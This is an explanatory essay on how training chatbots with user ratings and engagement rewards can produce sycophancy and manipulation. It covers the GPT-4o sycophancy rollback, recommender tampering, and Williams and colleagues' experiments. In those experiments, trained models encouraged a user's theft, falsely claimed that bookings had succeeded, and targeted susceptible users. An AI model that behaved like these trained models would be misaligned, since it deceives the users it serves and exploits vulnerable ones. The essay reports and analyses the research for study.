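Whether a user stays or leaves is easier to record than hearts or corrections, because every conversation either continues or ends. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots, trained a reward model on engagement labels derived automatically from user interactions. The system generated several replies and rejected those with low scores, so the language model itself did not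 have to change. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%.

Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, made the risk of leaving the reward for reinforcement learning. They first trained a simulated user on conversations between 250,000 real players and characters in an online game. The simulated user starts every message with a marker that shows whether it wants to continue or stop. Peng and colleagues reward the dialogue system according to the probability P of the stop marker:

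reward = 1 − min(2αP, 1)

At the start of training, α is 1, so a reply that leaves a 20% chance of the user stopping earns a reward of 0.6. A reply that leaves a chance of 50% or more earns nothing and ends the conversation. α rises by 0.02 every ten training steps, which makes the simulated user less patient.

A system that considered only the next turn's reward would favour the reply least likely to drive the user away immediately. Peng and colleagues therefore simulate several continuations of each candidate reply. The candidate's score is 30% the immediate reward and 70% the average reward at the end of these continuations. In a ten-turn conversation, the simulations cover about five turns at the beginning and fewer later on.

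In one example, a user who turned out to be exhausted by overtime said they wished the world would blow up tomorrow. A system trained without look-ahead made a joke, with a predicted 0.14 risk that the user would leave at that point. It later claimed to have written down the user's office address, and the user asked for the address and then left. The system trained with look-ahead asked what had happened. This reply had a higher immediate risk, 0.22, but the conversation lasted longer, so rewarding longer conversations favoured the kinder reply in this case.

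Longer conversations were not clearly better. With simulated users, reinforcement learning raised the average length from 3.91 exchanges to 5.23. Peng and colleagues also had five experts hold 20 conversations with each model, without knowing which was which. These conversations averaged 4.95 exchanges after reinforcement learning, up from 4.53 before, but the experts' engagement rating was 2.77 out of 4, compared with 2.79 before. An LLM judge's rating had risen from 3.70 to 3.82.

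The experts were few and were not ordinary players, so this is only weak evidence about real users. It does show that length and enjoyment do not always increase together. Peng and colleagues instructed their system not to use phrases such as "Wait" or "Don't rush" to hold on to people artificially, but the reward contains no such rule. An empty phrase that kept the simulated user talking would receive the same reward as a useful reply with the same effect.

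PyDial's reward subtracts a point for every turn, so it favours short conversations. That suits Ana, who wants one recommendation and then to leave. If a bank rewarded its assistant for continued conversation, it would train the assistant to keep her talking. Rewarding heart reactions could train it to say goodbye too early.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, agreeing with users or praising them regardless of accuracy or merit. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began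 restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Its second, published on 2 May, says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

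Meta's weights show how an added reward can weaken the influence of existing ones. In the version with a heart weight of 0.3, helpfulness and safety fell from 100% of the total weight to about 77%, although their own weights had not changed. OpenAI did not publish its weights and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. In some cases the model's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

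The model passed OpenAI's usual checks before release, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. It generally scored well on standard test sets and did well in a small live test. OpenAI judges live tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one relied partly on the same user reaction that the new reward encouraged. If users like being flattered, both the reward and the live test will favour a flattering model.

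Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in the live test liked it, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when live test results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates.

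In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. OpenAI did not commit in either account to removing thumbs ratings from the reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target if users eventually notice that flattery has served them badly, but it offers less protection against flattery they go on enjoying.

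### Do annotators speak for users?

Developers have a serious reason to use users' reactions despite these problems. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while real users have their own goals and circumstances. Jin and colleagues add that annotators judge requests outside the situations in which people make them. On this view, ordinary RLHF trains a chatbot to satisfy annotators rather than the people who use it.

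The WildChat personas support part of this argument by showing how much users differ. Among 5,000 users, 60% seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24% answers that a beginner could follow. No single set of guidelines can suit both groups. But 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious tone and only 4.9% a casual or humorous one, whereas training on hearts made Meta's model more bubbly. The comparison is rough because the two products have different users and an LLM inferred the WildChat preferences. Still, people who give hearts may not represent other users any better than annotators do. Hearts are rare and cluster in particular kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding and personal writing.

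*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models from Meta for chatting with user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained other models to predict user reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes. They found the reaction data noisy even after extensive filtering. They used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continuation, to help select example replies for training. They describe the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

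Their main reward came from annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the chatbots and a 19.4% rise in how much they used them. Annotators could evidently judge what would engage other people when asked to. However, the tests don't isolate the effect of the annotators' choices, because some of the gain came from new features such as image generation, and user reactions had helped to select training examples.

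Annotators' preferences did not prevent reward hacking either. The reward model scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual range. But in the live test, the amount of use fell by 2.9%, and the model had begun to overuse emoji. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

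The choice between annotators and users therefore matters less than the question each group answers. Nie and colleagues' annotators judged which reply was more engaging, so their preferences reflected the same commercial goal as many user reactions. Users know best whether a reply did what they asked and whether its tone suited them, and their corrections convey much of this. Ben can tell the bank's assistant that he didn't understand its explanation, but somebody else has to check whether the interest rate in it was right. Neither a heart reaction nor an annotator's preference for the friendlier reply will show whether he can afford the repayments.

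## How training on user feedback can teach manipulation

A user's rating depends on the user as well as on the reply, and a reply can change the user. Suppose Ben is wary of debt when he comes to the bank's assistant. The assistant can get a good rating by finding him a small loan that he can repay, or by wearing down his caution until a large loan pleases him. If wearing down his caution brings more reward, training will strengthen that behaviour, even if nobody at the bank wanted it.

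This requires no intention, and the system need not contain any description of what it is doing to Ben. Some replies happen to leave customers less cautious, those conversations get better ratings, and training makes similar replies more likely.

Influence can be harmless. For example, a clear explanation of loan interest might also make Ben more willing to borrow. Influence becomes manipulation if it deceives him or exploits a weakness, in a way he would not endorse if he saw how it worked. A good rating cannot show whether the system manipulated him.

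### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A system that serves people can change who uses it, for example by driving away people who are hard to please, or it can change what its users want. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its data by preventing the crashes it predicts.

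One apparent safeguard is to make the system short-sighted, with a discount factor γ of 0. Changing a user pays off only later, so a system that ignores later rewards should have no reason to do it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
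| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A program that maximises only its current reward should therefore always defect and average −0.5 per round, although constant cooperation would average 0. Cooperation here represents giving up reward now to bring about a change that increases it later, which is the behaviour the designers want to avoid.

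Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected, as intended. Cooperation spread when the team added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated benefited from their earlier moves, so they scored well and the selection step copied them. The procedure therefore favoured long-term reward even though each learner was still short-sighted. A short-sighted form of Q-learning also failed in three of five runs without any selection step, because its current move was correlated with its previous one.

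In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also changed users' interests more. The simulation had such changes built in, so the result shows only that the training can amplify them.

When a company builds several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best live results, it adds a selection step beyond training. Even if it trains each version on single replies, choosing by a week's usage favours any version that happens to make people want to use it more.

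### User tampering

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are usually designed to take future rewards into account. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering by comparing the policy a system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system exploits user tampering. The definition requires neither intention nor harm, so a tutoring system that learned to interest students in algebra would also meet it.

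To test whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated users who each received 30 political articles, one at a time. Each article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Drawing on research into social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side would make users more likely to click on articles from their own. The system received reward for clicks, and its only inputs were its past recommendations and which of them the user had clicked.

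The learned policy first showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leaning. In roughly the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it went back to left-wing articles, which by then attracted more clicks. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The simulation gave the policy no way to polarise centrists, and it matched their existing taste.

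In the middle phase, the system gives up some clicks now to get more later. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. With 15 left-wing recommendations still to come, the system more than makes up for this loss if the click rate on each rises by more than two percentage points.

A simple policy earned a similar total reward without tampering, by recommending the first ten articles at random and then keeping to the source with the most clicks per recommendation. Repeated training runs still converged on the polarising policy. A developer who looked only at the reward would have had little reason to suspect tampering. The experiment cannot show how real voters would respond, because its designers chose the polarising effect, but it does show that an ordinary learning algorithm will find and use such an effect if one exists.

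A bank's assistant could likewise learn to find out what worries a customer, make the worry worse and then offer a product that relieves it.

### Should earlier or later preferences count?

An ordinary MDP has one fixed reward function, so it cannot express the fact that Ben's view of a large loan may change during the conversation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a variable θ for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call the result a dynamic reward MDP. Its transition probabilities have the form

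P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action a can change both the situation s and the person θ. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), which means that the same action can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. Before anyone can add up the rewards, they have to decide which θ does the scoring.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He objects to the first exposure and scores it −100, but it converts him, and he scores each later exposure +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and 100 after three. Over three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If only his final opinion counts, a single exposure is enough to make this the best policy.

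Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table describes five of them.

| Whose judgement counts | Similar current practice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Recommenders that maximise clicks over time | Changing the user pays if later rewards cover the cost |
| The user's at the end | Standard RLHF, in which people judge finished replies | Any change pays if the user ends up approving |
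| The user's at the start | Long-term training on a reward model learned beforehand | The user's first views become fixed |
| The user's at the next step only | Recommenders that consider one click at a time | Quick effects such as clickbait still pay |
| Every version of the user the system could bring about | None | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

Of the other three, one uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system, one forbids any departure from that natural development, and one treats a single set of preferences as correct. Each of the eight objectives either allows influence that seems wrong or rules out too much. Related proposals penalise predicted preference shifts or use path-specific objectives, which ignore reward gained by changing the user.

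The choice between earlier and later preferences is hard because either can be mistaken. Suppose Ben starts with a rule never to borrow more than £5,000. After a month of friendly conversations with the assistant, he is pleased with it and wants to borrow £15,000. His earlier self would be dismayed, and using his initial preferences would have protected him. But suppose the rule came from a misunderstanding about interest, and he now sees that a larger loan would let him replace a more expensive one. Using his initial preferences would then have denied him an explanation he is glad to have had.

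The same mathematics can describe both desirable and undesirable influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in their own example can look desirable under a different narrative. The formal model may therefore be unable to separate education from manipulation, and somebody has to judge which influence is legitimate.

Even a system that serves a user's initial preferences may change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and then keeps him working as one even though he is miserable.

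Optimising over a longer horizon doesn't reliably prevent manipulation either. If changing a user lowers reward by c once and adds g to every later reward, the gains make up for the loss after c/g further steps, so a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that the system cannot reverse. A longer horizon does discourage clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but loses the user's trust later. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore reduce some incentives to manipulate and strengthen others.

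### An experiment with susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that training a chatbot on users' ratings can produce such behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small LLM that had already had safety training, in four simulated settings.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned |
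|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Asks about a contested topic in a way that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

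Another LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the model replied once or twice to each user in a sample. A further LLM, playing the user, rated every reply from 1 to 10. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the team labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes the positive examples more likely and the negative ones less likely without needing pairs of replies to the same message. The updated model held the next round of conversations, and training continued until ratings stopped rising.

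KTO has no special means of exploring, so the model could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. The original model behaved acceptably almost everywhere, except in some action-advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as borrowing and advised her on how to avoid getting caught. In the booking setting, when a flight booking failed, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

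At first, every simulated user rated such replies highly. Williams and colleagues thought this was particularly unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth, so they split the therapy users into two groups. One group rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour and the other rewarded good advice. The model also saw a short profile of each user, which suggested that people in the first group were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that people in the second were independent.

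Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. The profile in its input determined which kind of reply it gave.

A profile that calls someone gullible is a strong hint, so the team also tested weaker ones. Half the users in these tests were susceptible to manipulation. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to manipulate users who liked red and not those who liked blue, and learned this faster than with the original profiles. In another version, the two groups had identical openings, so the model could tell them apart only from how they responded. After training, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users.

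The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from the original on these tests. Further safety training and filtering the training data with automated judges were only partly effective.

The team also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always described the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often proposed deceiving the user for the user's own benefit. This written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the reply, so it is weak evidence that the model had anything like an intention.

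Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same kind of training. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the experiment does not show how a much larger model would respond.

### Why a susceptible 2% is enough

Suppose, as an invented example, that honest replies earn an average reward of 0.5 from every user, while manipulative replies earn 0.9 from a susceptible 2% and 0.1 from everyone else. A system that has to treat all users alike earns more by being honest, but if it can identify the susceptible users, it earns the most by manipulating them and being honest with everyone else.

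| Policy | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Manipulate everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Manipulate only the 2% | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.5 | 0.508 |

A system that treats all users alike scores far higher by being honest, and manipulation would score higher only if more than half of users were susceptible. The majority's ratings therefore protect the susceptible minority, but personalisation removes that protection. A system that can recognise susceptible users gains 0.4 from each one it manipulates and loses nothing with the others, so targeted manipulation scores higher than honesty however small the susceptible group is.

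The small rise in the average, 0.008, offers limited protection. If the model changes its behaviour in only 2% of conversations, any penalty for drifting from the original model applies only in those conversations, so it shrinks in proportion to the gain. A small group supplies fewer examples, which may slow learning, but selecting extreme ratings can offset this. In a scheme that keeps the top sixteenth of conversations, a 2% group whose conversations were all kept would supply about a third of the positive examples.

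The system doesn't have to be certain about a user. If p is the probability that a user is susceptible, manipulation pays when

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) > 0.5

which means when p is above one half. Starting from 2%, the system would need evidence at least 49 times as likely to come from a susceptible user as from anyone else. A single remark will rarely be that informative, but a detailed user profile or several months of conversations might be. When half of users are susceptible, very weak evidence is enough. This may be why the model in the identical-openings version also manipulated many users who were not susceptible.

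Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. A developer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user.

### Are simulated users too easy to manipulate?

Williams and colleagues built the susceptibility into their simulation, so their results don't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. They accept that some details are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in the action-advice setting, users who took the harmful step had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly. In three of the four settings, the LLM that played the user was also the one the team was training, so some of the learned replies may exploit quirks of Llama rather than weaknesses that people share.

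These points weaken any estimate of how often manipulation would arise or how extreme it would be. They weaken the finding about targeting much less, because it requires only that some users reward harmful replies and that something in the input identifies those users. The favourite-colour result suggests that this clue need not be naturally connected to gullibility. The booking result doesn't depend on gullibility, since anyone who can't see that the booking failed might give the assistant a thumbs-up. A real traveller would find out eventually, but the thumbs-up might already be in the training data by then.

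Studies with real people provide some supporting evidence. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were judging correctness, and the models had little information about them as individuals, so the study supports the claim that human feedback can reward misleading answers, but not the claim that models learn to target particular users. Live tests have also shown that users' reactions can reward unwanted habits. For example, when Han and colleagues trained a model on heart reactions, it learned to say goodbye early, though this is hardly manipulation.

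Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people towards serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback. Without a comparison with other platforms, this cannot show that the training caused the chatbots' behaviour.

The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. Its conversations lasted one or two turns, and in most settings the model exploited how users already rated replies instead of changing what they wanted. The team tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with the shorter ones. Theory and simulated recommenders support the slow change in Ben's attitude to debt, but these chatbot experiments did not reproduce it.

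*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) groups the 2% result with the study by Wen and others and a 2026 paper by Hu and others, as evidence that feedback optimisation, flawed training examples or biased users can make models manipulative or dishonest. These studies use different methods, so the other two support the 2% result but do not replicate it.

Better simulators could answer part of the objection. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator for messages that an LLM judge cannot easily distinguish from a real user's. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator trained on samples from 636 million real engagement events, such as likes and shares. Both simulators learn from people's past reactions, so they may poorly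 predict responses to tactics that no earlier system had tried. Testing such tactics directly would expose real users to them, which Williams and colleagues avoided because of the cost and ethical problems.

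## What personalised systems do to beliefs, agreement and attachment

Experiments with real people, and records of their conversations, show more directly than simulations how far a personalised chatbot changes its users. They also help to show whether a chatbot influences Ben because it has information about him or because its general manner would influence anybody. In the second case, deleting Ben's user profile will not protect him.

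Very little of this evidence comes from systems that used reinforcement learning to learn from their own users. In most of the experiments, researchers gave instructions, personal facts or a memory to a model whose training had finished.

### Persuasion with and without personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in short online debates on American political and social questions. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these details to choose more persuasive arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from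 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

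Only GPT-4 with personal data did significantly better than the human baseline, but this advantage could have come from the data or from the opponent being an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of the data. The odds were 48.7% higher with it, a difference the article originally reported as significant. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error and found that the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). The corrected interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have made no difference or may have more than doubled the odds.

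*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. In each conversation, an LLM argued for a set position over two to ten turns, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Averaged over the conditions, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

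The team supplied personal data in three ways. They added the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the prompt, trained models on conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political details, and gave all of it to a reward model that chose between replies. Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment. Most other changes they examined had larger effects.

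| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal data, all three methods | 0.43 |
| Training open models to copy persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Reward model chooses each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model chooses each reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
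| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, whose methods outsiders cannot see. The newer version was released a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy.

The reward model is the closest these experiments came to reinforcement learning. The team trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. The chatbot's weights did not change, and neither did those in Chai Research's system for longer conversations. Reinforcement learning with the same reward might have a larger effect, because it can make a model produce replies it rarely wrote before.

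Personal data mattered little compared with the choice of model and instructions, but with commercial models it added only slightly less than optimisation with a reward model did.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

For their headline figure, Salvi and colleagues compare an AI that has personal data with a person who has none. Hackenburg and colleagues compare AI systems with and without the data. On this second comparison, Salvi and colleagues' corrected debate result is uncertain, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a small benefit in their larger experiment, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

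The debate experiment was also much less precise, with about 150 participants facing each version of GPT-4. Its best estimate is higher than the effect in the larger experiment, but its interval is wide enough to include an effect that small. The estimate of 48.7% higher odds would raise a participant's 50% chance of ending above a particular level of agreement to about 60%.

Message length may explain some of the remaining gap. The debate prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, so it could not present many facts. When a chatbot can make only one point, knowing which point will appeal to the listener could matter more. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

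In both experiments, "without personal data" means without data collected beforehand. Participants still revealed something about themselves as they talked, and the model could respond to it. The experiments therefore measure the value of giving the model a profile in advance, and could understate the value of adapting to a person.

A small average effect can also include a large effect on a few people. If personal data made no difference to 98% of participants and moved the other 2% by 21 points, the average gain would be 0.42 points. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model singled out a minority of this size. The small average in political persuasion is therefore reassuring about most people, but it is weak evidence about the most susceptible.

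### The advantage of writing more

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with expert human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. They gave recent commercial models written instructions but did not train them further. They also did not compare versions with and without personal data, so the results concern the models' general behaviour, not the effect of personalisation.

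In three of the four experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten UK policies. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | None | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 5.6 |
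| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, with about eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12.

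This fits the earlier debates, in which GPT-4 had to be brief and, without personal data, was not significantly more persuasive than people. Together, the results suggest that much of the AI's persuasive advantage comes from how much information it can supply, although the limit also changed the pace of the conversation.

Some of that information is wrong. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of accurate claims fell by about two percentage points when they used their reward model to choose open models' replies. The errors were probably a by-product of making more claims, because nobody had rewarded inaccuracy and telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive.

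Participants in the 2026 experiments rarely noticed false claims, and the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The hearts that Han and colleagues used as a reward were also a poor signal of false claims.

The AI also changed participants' behaviour. In the fourth experiment, they could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to one of 18 professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

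Most of the change in attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team also could not detect an effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. These results come from one or a few conversations with a stranger. A personalised assistant may talk to the same person every day, and the experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

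### Memory and agreement

The chatbots in those experiments were told to change people's minds. An everyday assistant more often influences its users by agreeing with what they already think. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are more likely to agree with a user when they have information about that user.

For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. Researchers then gave five LLMs ten short accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

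Each model answered with no context, with a student's chat history, or with a short memory profile that an LLM wrote from that history. For comparison, the team also gave the models generic conversations of similar length that were unrelated to the student. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's chat history | Memory profile |
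|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no rise reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no rise reported | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose by 45 points, from 30% to about 75%. The estimates strictly apply to one reference group, because the statistical model allowed the effect to vary with students' gender and politics, but those variations were not significant.

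Unrelated conversations produce much of the increase seen with students' own chat histories. For Gemini, a student's own history added only three points more than somebody else's generic conversations, and for GPT 4.1 Mini it added one point less. The difference for Llama was ten points, but that result is less reliable because the team had to discard many contexts that made the model write nonsense.

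The memory profiles had a much larger effect in three models, but each profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instruction from that of the facts in the profile. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the user's history. If they are right, a developer could reduce sycophancy by changing the instruction while keeping the memory. For example, the bank's assistant might use its note that Ben is new to borrowing to decide how to explain a loan, but not to decide whether to approve of his plan.

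Another result also suggests that the personal facts do not explain the sycophancy. The students rated how accurately Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini could describe their personalities, and the models were not significantly more sycophantic towards students who gave them higher ratings.

The pattern was different for political explanations. Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini described a possible government policy on each of ten topics, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each answer reflected their own views. Adding the chat history made no significant difference on average. But when the model could infer a student's politics very accurately from the history, its answers scored higher than when it could infer nothing, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT. Personal information mattered in this task because the model needed it to know which views to reflect.

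Only the models' input changed. Their weights stayed fixed, with no new reinforcement learning, so tests of a model without context can miss a large change in its behaviour. However, the study was small and used one simple way of building a memory, and commercial products may build theirs differently.

### What flattering advice does to people

To find out whether agreement does harm, researchers have to measure its effect on the person who receives it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common such agreement is. They gave 11 LLMs 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

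The team then ran two experiments on the consequences. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a reply that supported their behaviour or one that said they were wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot the team had made either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

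The differences below are between people who received sycophantic replies and people who received the others, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant steps such as apologising or changing one's behaviour. The effects were smaller with real conflicts, perhaps because people already had settled opinions about them or because the conversations varied more. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, so the results don't show how many people went on to apologise.

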